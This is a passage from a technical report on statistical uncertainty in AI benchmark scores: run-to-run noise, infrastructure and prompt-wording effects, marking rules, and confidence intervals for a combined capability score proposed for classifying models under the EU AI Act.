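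They also calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a true difference 80% of the time takes two runs per agent for a five-point gap, nine for two points and 36 for one point. These run counts apply only to differences on the 500 tasks in the test. Suppose two agents each have a between-task variance of 0.13 and their scores across tasks have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for scores in this range. Even with unlimited runs, the paired 95% interval for the difference in their ability on similar tasks would be ±3.2 points (again the present author's calculation). A two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, which nine runs could detect, would therefore be too small to show that one agent is better at repairing software in general.

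### A test environment that varies

The evaluator also decides how much memory and processing power an agent's computer has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and a gap that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

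Technical failures explain part of the difference. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. But the score barely changed between the strictest setting and three times the recommendation, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommendation and no limit, the score rose by almost four points, although errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software libraries, which works only if the machine has enough memory. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed even on a small machine.

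So the resource limits partly determine which skill the test measures, and they can favour one model over another even if both get the same machine. More runs would not remove this effect, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points until the set-ups are documented and matched. The effect was smaller on 227 SWE-bench problems, where giving the agent five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this formally. The company tested mainly its own models, so the size of these effects on other companies' models is uncertain.

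The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors. Environments can also change after release because the tasks depend on outside software. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged. This matters for a law that refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, because a regulator who compared a candidate's score on the repaired test with the reference model's old score could credit the candidate with up to 12 points that came from the repairs. Testing both models on the same version avoids most of the problem.

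### A ceiling on what repetition can achieve

If the set-up is fixed, evaluators can average out the remaining run-to-run noise over repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculated how much this would improve a score's precision in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, which produced 15,840 answers. LeetCode's automatic judge marked them.

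Their starting point is the same variance formula as Miller's. With b for the between-question variance and w for the within-question variance, the variance of a score on n questions is (b + w)/n with one run and b/n with unlimited runs. Dividing the first by the second gives

Ceiling = 1 + w/b

This ceiling is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance. The number of problems cancels out, so the ceiling depends only on how the model's successes and failures are spread across them. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, w is zero, the ceiling is 1 and repetition doesn't help. Repetition is more useful when the model solves many problems only some of the time, because w is then large. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition narrows it by a fraction 1 − 1/√ceiling.

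The median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the typical model's interval by 14%. The highest ceiling was 1.71, which corresponds to a 23% narrowing. These figures exclude two models with inconsistent settings. The gains are limited because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome all five times, so repeating them added very little information.

Evaluators can also misuse repeated runs by counting every answer as independent evidence. Treating the answers from five runs on 99 problems as answers to 495 separate questions gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99 problems, because it includes their differences in difficulty as noise. When Zhou and colleagues compared the models in pairs and allowed for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs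 of neighbours in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable, as were the top three models.

The ceiling of 1.71 applies to one test at a fairly low temperature (0.3), with one answer per problem and no tools. Other tests can have higher ceilings. For R1 on AIME 2024, the ceiling could be as high as 2.3, given the variances in the earlier calculation.

The SWE-bench results allow a rough check for agents (the present author's calculation). With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Results were therefore mixed on 37.4% of tasks, compared with about 20% of the LeetCode problems. Five attempts with mixed results split either 1–4 or 2–3, giving an estimated within-task variance of 0.2 or 0.3. Averaged over all tasks, the variance is between 0.075 and 0.112, which puts the ceiling between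 1.5 and 2.0. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the same calculation gives 1.3 to 1.5. Repetition helps more with some agents than it did on LeetCode, but even a ceiling of 2.0 limits the improvement to 29%.

### Three intervals for current models

A test of frontier coding agents shows how much the choice of interval can matter. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had experienced engineers write 100 new programming tasks, partly because models had memorised solutions to some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers work for Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers, and the benchmark is a Toptal product. Seven models attempted each task five times and could earn partial credit. The table shows the top three. The last column is this report's estimate, based on the published intervals and the average variation between runs of the same task.

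| Model | Score (%) | Task-sampling interval | Run-to-run interval | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 2.0 |

The **task-sampling interval** estimates how far the score might move if the engineers had written a different, equally reasonable set of 100 tasks. It comes from the spread of the task scores, each averaged over five runs, so it already includes the run-to-run noise left after averaging.

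The **run-to-run interval** shows how much the score might change if the same model attempted the same 100 tasks again. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculate it from the overall scores of the five runs. Five scores are too few for a reliable estimate of spread, and Fable's interval of ±0.4 looks too small. Its scores on a single task varied by 16.9 points on average, more than any other model's. If this variation is independent across tasks, it implies a run-to-run interval of at least ±1.5 (the present author's calculation), so Fable's five overall scores were probably close together by chance.

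Judging whether one model is better than another requires the paired interval for the difference between their scores. Opus led Astra by 3.6 points, with a paired interval from 1.4 points behind to 9.7 ahead, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. The same method did distinguish Fable from Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose scores differed by 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The run-to-run intervals for the top two models are 65.4% to 69.2% for Opus and 62.2% to 65.2% for Astra. They do not overlap, so Opus is probably ahead on these 100 tasks. But Astra did better on 41 of them, and another 100 tasks could have reversed the order. Someone who had only the run-to-run intervals would miss this and conclude that Opus was clearly ahead.

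Under the AI Act, this mistake could help a provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk duties. In a rebuttal, the provider tries to show that its model falls short of the frontier, and a run-only interval can make a small deficit look well established. The paired interval ranges from Astra being slightly better than Opus to being almost ten points worse, so with a parity margin of five points the result is "cannot tell".

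None of these intervals accounts for how the evaluators ran the test. They excluded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus and 55 by Gemini. These runs arguably should have counted as failures, so repeating them may have raised both scores.

### When to pay for more runs and when for more questions

For a claim about capability, adding questions usually helps more than adding runs. Doubling the number of questions narrows the interval by 29%, whatever the ceiling. Unlimited runs would narrow it by the same amount only if the ceiling is 2. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, unlimited further runs would reduce Opus's interval from ±4.7 points to about ±4.5, while another 100 tasks of the same kind would reduce it to ±3.3 (this report's calculation).

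Evaluators still need more than one run to separate the two kinds of variance, but Zhou and colleagues found that two or three are enough. They estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of the problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, versus 0.16 with all five runs. An evaluator can therefore calculate the ceiling from two or three runs, then decide whether more runs are worth the money.

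Cost can change the answer. A good new question may need days of expert work, while another run needs only computer time. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per question is

R* = √( (w / b) × (cost of a new question / cost of one run) )

With the typical LeetCode values, w/b is 0.28, and the formula gives more than one run once a question costs about 3.5 times as much as a run. Because the number of runs must be whole, two runs beat one only when that ratio is above about seven (the present author's calculation). For an agent like Opus on ExpertCrowd-SWE, with w/b at about 0.34, the best number is around two runs if a new task costs ten times as much as a run, and around six if it costs 100 times as much. The exact number is not critical, because precision changes slowly near the optimum.

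More runs are the right choice when the question is about a fixed test. For example, a regulator might want to check a provider's published score. If the regulator uses the same questions and set-up, the choice of questions cannot explain a discrepancy, and enough runs will show whether the published score was typical or lucky.

Neither purchase corrects for an unsuitable set-up. The evaluator has to repeat the comparison under several reasonable set-ups and see whether the gap survives.

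## Reworded prompts and failed test set-ups

Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrated the combined capability score they proposed to the EU's Joint Research Centre by running 33 models on four benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company without R1's reasoning training, came fifth. R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four answer options would give about 25%. DeepSeek had reported a score of 71.5%.

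The set-up was at fault. R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it kept running out of tokens before it submitted anything. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain this next to their table, call the testing of R1 "broken" and present the exercise as a proof of concept. But an evaluator who had only the score and its error bar could not have known that the test had failed.

A score of 7.1% corresponds to 14 correct answers out of 198, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of 3.5% to 10.6%. (The calculations on R1 are the present author's.) The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for scores near zero, is 4.3% to 11.5%. The upper ends of both intervals are about 60 points below the score DeepSeek published. The broken test looks more precise than a working one, with a margin of ±3.6 points compared with ±6.3 for a single run at 71.5%, because the standard error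 shrinks as a score approaches zero. Repeating the test would have narrowed the interval further without correcting the score, since R1 would have hit the same token limit every time.

If R1 was right on 71.5% of the questions it finished, it finished only about 20 of the 198. Counting the other 178 as wrong gives a score of 7%. Treating them as unknown means the score could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Counting unfinished answers as wrong is fair when the limit is part of the task, as in a timed exam, but not when someone set the limit without checking whether the models could work within it.

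A regulator can catch failures like this by counting blank answers and looking for scores below the guessing rate. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model in the table, scored 1.5% on GPQA Diamond but 80.5% on HumanEval, a programming test, which suggests that something went wrong there too. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a test procedure for official use that specifies the prompt style, temperature and number of runs but no token limit, so the same failure could happen again. They also suggest, as an illustration, that a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, needs no further testing. R1 scored 49.9% in the faulty run, so under that rule it would not have been tested further.

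### Formatting and paraphrase experiments

An evaluator can find and fix a token limit that is too low. Prompt sensitivity is harder to fix because several reasonable prompts can give different scores.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, colons, line breaks and the numbering of options. They drew ten layouts at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Gaps were still large for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. If scores follow a bell curve across layouts, the best and worst of ten are typically about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so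 a gap of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 (the present author's calculation).

The layout also affected which model came out ahead. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points with another layout. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant in a paired test on 1,000 questions. A paired test accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt, so it can support opposite conclusions with two different prompts.

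For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand and kept roughly 200 per task. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 examples with each paraphrase. Small edits could have large and opposite effects on different models. In a task that asks for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46.

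On one task, a model called T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues chose this example because these two paraphrases disagreed most about the ranking, out of about 15,000 possible pairs among 175 paraphrases. It therefore shows the worst case, and some of the disagreement is due to chance in which questions were sampled, since each score used only 100 examples. Kendall's W is more representative because it measures agreement across all the paraphrases. It is 1 if they all rank the models identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

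### How much came from the marking

The marking in these experiments was rigid. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability, instead of letting it write a full reply. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key on many tasks, so a model could lose a point for phrasing a correct answer differently.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of marking. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and had one of the seven, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid marking. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid marking and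 0.5 points with the judge. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be an error, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The judge's verdicts closely matched those of three human markers.

They also tested a small Llama 2 model, from the family in which Sclar and colleagues had found the 76-point gap. The standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge marked the answers. The tasks and prompts differed from those Sclar and colleagues used, but the drop suggests that marking caused a good part of the earlier gap.

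The evidence on rankings is less reassuring. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Adding three commercial models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90, probably because they were so far ahead of the open models that even an imprecise test would rank them higher. The 0.50 figure is more relevant to a parity test, which compares models that are close together.

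Human markers also found that Gemma 2 was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of a sample of GPQA questions. Changing the template affects the total score little if gains on some questions cancel losses on others, which they do more completely as questions are added. A wording that helps or hurts a model across the whole test is a bigger problem because its effects don't cancel.

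A model that acts as judge also needs a prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five paraphrased prompts gave very different rankings of four models on a reading test, with a rank correlation of only 0.18. Each ranking used 100 examples, so some of the variation is sampling noise. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a different judge model, but did not test different wordings of the judge's instructions. For mathematics, an alternative is software that recognises equivalent expressions, which gave rankings as stable as the judge's on one benchmark.

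### The size of the effect in newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. They made several changes of each kind to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in score. The table shows these drops in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

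| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Typos, split words and extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |

The last row matters to people who use models with messy text, but it is little help in estimating benchmark uncertainty, since no regulator would deliberately put typos in an official test. Paraphrases are more relevant. They hardly affected Opus but could lower GPT-5's score by almost six points, so an unlucky choice of wording could change the gap between the two by more than five points.

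These figures probably overstate the typical effect, because each is the worst result in its group, taken from single runs, and run-to-run noise makes the worst result look worse. The models also had to reply with only the letter of an option, and GPT-5 had most of its reasoning switched off. When Romanou and colleagues let Opus reason first, its average drop under three word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, so reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem.

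They also found that a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases, where even two neighbours swapping places counted as a change in order. Rank correlations with the original order were around 0.9 for extra spaces and split words, and around 0.65 for quotation marks and line breaks.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much larger numbers for eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They reworded each problem about 20 times and used a lenient judge. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Its average score could still be the same after rewording, because a model that answers each of 21 wordings correctly 95.5% of the time, independently, will get all 21 right on only 38% of problems (the present author's calculation). The result does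 show that individual answers change with the wording even under lenient marking. Some of the rewordings may also have made problems harder to understand, since Thakur and colleagues used a model to check that the answer stayed the same and did not compare its verdicts with human judgement.

Other newer models' scores barely change with the prompt. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), a test of electricity-grid calculations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right answer in 37% to 38% of cases with each of the four prompt formats.

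When a capable model can answer freely and the marking recognises equivalent answers, rewording often moves the total score by about a point or less. Effects of five points or more are still possible, especially when the model has to answer without reasoning, and they also occur when the prompt contains worked examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the examples. Open-ended tasks are also sensitive to wording. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of organisms that models invent for another planet, the median rank correlation between two wordings was 0.75.

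Even a small effect can reorder models with similar scores. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on equivalent wordings of mathematics problems. GPT-4o tied for first and a Claude Sonnet model came seventh on one type of rewording, but Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh on another. The largest reversals involved groups of about 25 problems, where one or two answers can change a model's rank.

### Two models that swap places

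In the earlier fictional example, the candidate model scored 72% and the reference model scored 76% on a 200-question test. Suppose the evaluator repeats the test with four more prompt wordings, running each model once per wording.

| Wording | Candidate (%) | Reference (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 76 | −4 |
| 2 | 75 | 73 | +2 |
| 3 | 71 | 76 | −5 |
| 4 | 74 | 75 | −1 |
| 5 | 73 | 75 | −2 |
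| Average | 73 | 75 | −2 |

With wording 2, the candidate is 2 points ahead. If every wording has the same paired margin as in pattern A, ±5.5 points, the interval for wording 2 runs from 3.5 points behind to 7.5 ahead, and the candidate passes a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. With wording 1, the result is "cannot tell", as in pattern A, so a provider who could choose the wording could get a pass by using wording 2.

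To include the wording in the interval, the evaluator needs the variance of the gap, rather than of each model's score, because effects that both models share cancel out. For m wordings with K runs each,

Variance of the average gap = Q + P/m + R/(m × K)

Q is the variance from the choice of questions, P is the variance of the gap across wordings, and R is the run-to-run variance of the gap for a single run.

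The five gaps in the table have a variance of 7.5, which includes both the effect of wording (P) and run-to-run noise (R). The ±5.5 margin corresponds to a variance of 7.9 for one wording. If 5.7 of this comes from the questions (Q) and 2.2 from run-to-run noise, then P is 7.5 − 2.2 = 5.3. The next table compares four ways to run the test.

| Plan | Answers per model | Margin ignoring wording | Margin including wording |
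|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 200 | ±5.5 | ±7.1 |
| One wording, five runs | 1,000 | ±4.9 | ±6.6 |
| Five wordings, one run each | 1,000 | ±4.9 | ±5.3 |
| Five wordings, 40 questions each | 200 | ±5.5 | ±5.9 |

Running the test five times with one wording shrinks the reported margin but leaves most of the real uncertainty. Dividing the 200 questions among five wordings and asking each question once reduces the uncertainty more, with a fifth as many answers. This holds if both models get the same wording for each question and a given wording affects the gap between them about equally across the test. Even with unlimited wordings and runs, the margin would still be ±4.7 because the 200 questions stay the same.

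With all five wordings, the average gap is −2 points and the interval runs from 7.3 behind to 3.3 ahead. The result at a five-point margin is "cannot tell". The interval should really be somewhat wider, since five wordings give only a rough estimate of P. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and the calculations are the present author's.)

### Choosing prompts for an official test

The simplest approach is to use one fixed prompt for every model, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. The evaluator writes the instructions, sets the answer format, token limit and marking rule, and tries them on a few questions with each model to catch blank or unreadable answers. The settings then stay fixed for the full test. This takes little work, is easy to check, and stops providers from picking a favourable wording. But the variance still includes all of P, and a shared prompt can favour some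 models over others. Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that worked well for one model often worked less well for another.

To reduce P, the evaluator can write or generate a sample of ordinary prompt wordings and remove any that change the task. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 84% to 90% of their machine-written paraphrases were valid, and that leaving the faulty ones in barely changed the rankings. The evaluator then gives all models the same wordings, averages the results, and reports the spread between wordings along with the interval for the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing the exact template, the number of variants and the rule for combining them, among other settings.

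Sampling many prompts need not take much computation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes PromptEval, a method that spreads questions over many templates and uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results. Its developers used it to estimate the range of MMLU scores over 100 templates with as much computation as two ordinary tests. The best and worst templates were about 10 points apart within a subject, but the rankings of models averaged over subjects stayed mostly the same.

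The evaluator could instead look for the best prompt for each model. This fits the idea of a capability well, since a model that can solve a problem when asked in one ordinary way is able to solve it. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest this measure for developers who will build a product around a single prompt. A model's best score can be far higher than its average. On a rhyming task, two models each reached 74% with their best paraphrase but averaged 17% and 15%.

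The search for the best prompt has to use one set of questions and the final score another, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. If ten wordings are equally good and each score has two points of independent noise, the highest-scoring one will look about three points better than it is (the present author's calculation). In the electricity-grid test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with one format on 50 cases and with a different one on 100 new cases. Both models in a comparison also need an equally thorough search, or the one that gets more attempts has an advantage.

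For a parity test, a sample of prompts is the better default. It lets the evaluator measure how much the verdict depends on wording, and neither side can gain by searching harder for a favorable prompt. But a failed set-up still distorts the average. If one of the five wordings in the example had made the candidate run out of tokens and score 7%, as R1 did, its average would have dropped by about 13 points. The evaluator has to find and fix such failures before calculating the average.

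## A capability score proposed for the EU: the point-estimate reading

Even when every test has run properly, someone has to decide from the scores whether the model matches the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the evaluator combine a model's benchmark scores into one number and check whether it reaches that of a chosen reference model. This is close to the point-estimate reading of "match".

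The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released the proposal in October 2025 as one of six external studies meant to inform how the EU applies the AI Act. The three authors present their own views, not the Commission's, and leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

### From four scores to one number

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements in a few numbers. The evaluator starts with a table of models and their scores. For each benchmark, the evaluator subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so that all benchmarks are on the same scale. The analysis then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability. For their 33 models and four benchmarks, it works out as

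Score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

where P, G, M and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. (MATH-level-5 is the hardest of the five levels of the MATH benchmark.) OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which gives 0.98 with these rounded weights and 0.99 with the exact ones.

The four benchmarks have nearly equal influence on the standardised scale, between 23% and 26% each. GPQA Diamond still gets the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were the least spread out. The published weights imply a spread of about 15 points on GPQA and 20 to 24 on the other three (present author's calculation). Dividing by a small spread magnifies real differences between models and noise by the same factor.

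This single number accounts for 69% of the variance in the table, and a second, independent component accounts for another 18%. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at general knowledge can therefore get the same score as one that is average at both. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the results of methods of this kind depend on which models and benchmarks are included, and that a few underlying factors are hard to reconcile with how uneven language models' abilities are. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge much of this and warn that the populations of models and benchmarks are "volatile".

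The table behind these weights has errors besides DeepSeek-R1's failed run. It lists the smallest Llama 2 model at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, far above GPT-4o's 47.6%, which is not believable. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing entries statistically, and this may be one of them. Such entries affect every model's score because they change the averages and spreads used to calculate it.

The paper also includes a simpler version with equal weights, or with weights that the regulator chooses. With equal weights, the score is the average of the four percentages, which is easier to explain.

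### The threshold and the test procedure

The regulator picks a reference model at the edge of the group it wants to include, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for illustration, which sets the threshold at 0.99. They called the choice arbitrary and noted that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Eight of the other 32 models match or exceed GPT-4o's score.

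Most models would not need the full set of tests. A model that passes the first cut-off, on MMLU-Pro, is then tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH-level-5, where the suggested cut-offs are 40% and 45%. Only the remaining models are tested on the other benchmarks and receive a combined score. All the percentages are illustrative. The procedure specifies one run of MMLU-Pro and the average of three runs on each of the other three benchmarks, at temperature 1 and with no worked examples in the prompt.

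Every six months, the regulator would review the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions. It would drop a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of the maximum score. Regular updates are needed because it is hard to keep benchmarks current as models become more capable, as the European Commission (2025) has also noted. But changing the benchmarks also changes their weights, so a score of 0.99 in one edition would not be equivalent to 0.99 in the next.

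### The missing error bars

The proposal gives no confidence intervals for the combined score. They are easy to add, because the four tests have different questions and their sampling errors are therefore independent. Each test's standard error is multiplied by its weight, and the results are squared and added:

SE(score) = √( Σ weight² × SE² )

The table shows this calculation for GPT-4o. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), and HumanEval has 164, according to Miller. The published scores on GPQA Diamond and HumanEval are consistent with a single run of each full test (GPT-4o's 43.9% on GPQA Diamond is 87 out of 198). The count of 1,324 questions for MATH-level-5 is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it. All the calculations on the combined score are this report's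 own and treat the questions as independent and the weights as fixed.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o (%) | Standard error (points) | Error after weighting | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5 | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 43.9 | 3.5 | 0.115 | 80.5% |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6 | 1.4 | 0.032 | 6.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2 | 2.3 | 0.046 | 12.8% |

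The combined standard error is 0.13, so GPT-4o's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.24. Four fifths of the variance comes from GPQA Diamond, which has few questions and the largest multiplier. MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions make its part of the score very precise but barely improve the precision of the total.

The next table compares GPT-4o with the models around it. The intervals are unpaired, because Hobbhahn and colleagues published only total scores.

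| Model | Score | Point-estimate verdict | 95% interval for the gap to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | match | +0.43 to +1.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | match | −0.02 to +0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | match | −0.25 to +0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | no match | −0.41 to +0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | no match | −0.55 to +0.16 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.74 | no match | −0.62 to +0.11 |
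| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | no match | −0.83 to −0.11 |

Five models are statistically indistinguishable from the reference model, but the point-estimate rule classifies two of them as matching it and three as not matching. Mistral Large scores 0.05 below the threshold. Each correct GPQA answer adds 0.017 to the score, so four more correct answers out of 198 would have put it above the threshold. If its true score is 0.94 and the threshold stays fixed, it would score above the threshold about 35% of the time on new sets of equally hard questions.

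The same five models are also indistinguishable from GPT-4o under the simpler, equally weighted version of the score. GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%, and an unpaired comparison has a margin of error of about three points.

The cut-offs for the earlier tiers are noisy too. GPT-4o, the model that defines the threshold, cleared the 40% mark on GPQA Diamond by less than four points, with a standard error of 3.5 points. In a single run on another set of 198 questions, it would score below 40% about one time in seven.

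### What pairing and repeated runs would add

With question-level results, the evaluator could make a paired comparison between each model and GPT-4o. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If this rule of thumb holds here, the margin for the gap would fall from ±0.36 to about ±0.25. Gemini 1.5 Flash would then be clearly ahead of GPT-4o, and Nova Pro would be almost exactly at the threshold of significance. The other three would still be indistinguishable from GPT-4o.

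Pairing sometimes gains less than this. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3. The unpaired and paired tests each found five significant differences among the 15 pairs of models, and correcting for the 15 comparisons reduced that to three. Without a correction, a simulation of four equally good models showed a false difference in at least one of the six pairs 19% of the time. A regulator who checks dozens of models against one reference has the same problem. The errors are also linked, because an unluckily low score for the reference model lowers the bar for every candidate.

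With the proposed three runs, GPT-4o's standard error would fall from 0.13 to 0.12 if models vary between runs as little as they typically did on the LeetCode problems, or to 0.10 with the larger run-to-run variance in Miller's example. Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from question difficulty. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. If that variation makes up between half and four fifths of the paired variance, three runs would narrow the margin from ±0.25 to between ±0.17 and ±0.21. That would separate Nova Pro from GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, but not Qwen2.5-72B or Mistral Large. To resolve a gap of 0.05 with one run per question, all four tests would need about 25 times as many questions.

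### Fifty tasks for coding agents

The four benchmarks in the example consist only of questions, and Hobbhahn and colleagues want the real version to test agents too. They suggest SWE-bench Verified, but running all 500 tasks might cost too much, so they selected a subset of 50. As a rule of thumb, they consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

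For a model that solves half of the tasks, a single run on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points, and a 95% interval of ±14 points. The full benchmark would narrow the interval to ±4.4 points. In an unpaired comparison of two such models on the subset, the margin on the difference is almost ±20 points, or ten tasks.

If this subset, the most relevant test for agents, joined the other four benchmarks with equal weights, it would contribute about 70% of the noise variance in the average. A regulator could save money more safely by shortening MMLU-Pro. Running only 2,000 of its questions would raise its standard error from 0.4 to 1.0 points, still much lower than for the other small tests.

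### Stable rankings and unstable neighbours

In one robustness test, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to every benchmark score, with a standard deviation of 2.5, 5 or 10 points. They compared the new ranking with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.97, 0.91 and 0.82, respectively. (The report prints a second value, 0.72, beside the 0.82, but it does not correspond to a whole number of swapped pairs.) They conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but call the analysis preliminary.

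Tau is easier to interpret as a count of pairs in the wrong order. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the share of such pairs as (1 − tau)/2. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so the three noise levels reversed 9, 23 and 48 of them. Most pairs were never in doubt, since by the present author's count 472 are more than 0.36 apart, which is wider than the unpaired margin in the comparison with GPT-4o. For example, no plausible amount of noise will put the weakest Llama 2 model ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. Every such pair moves tau closer to 1.

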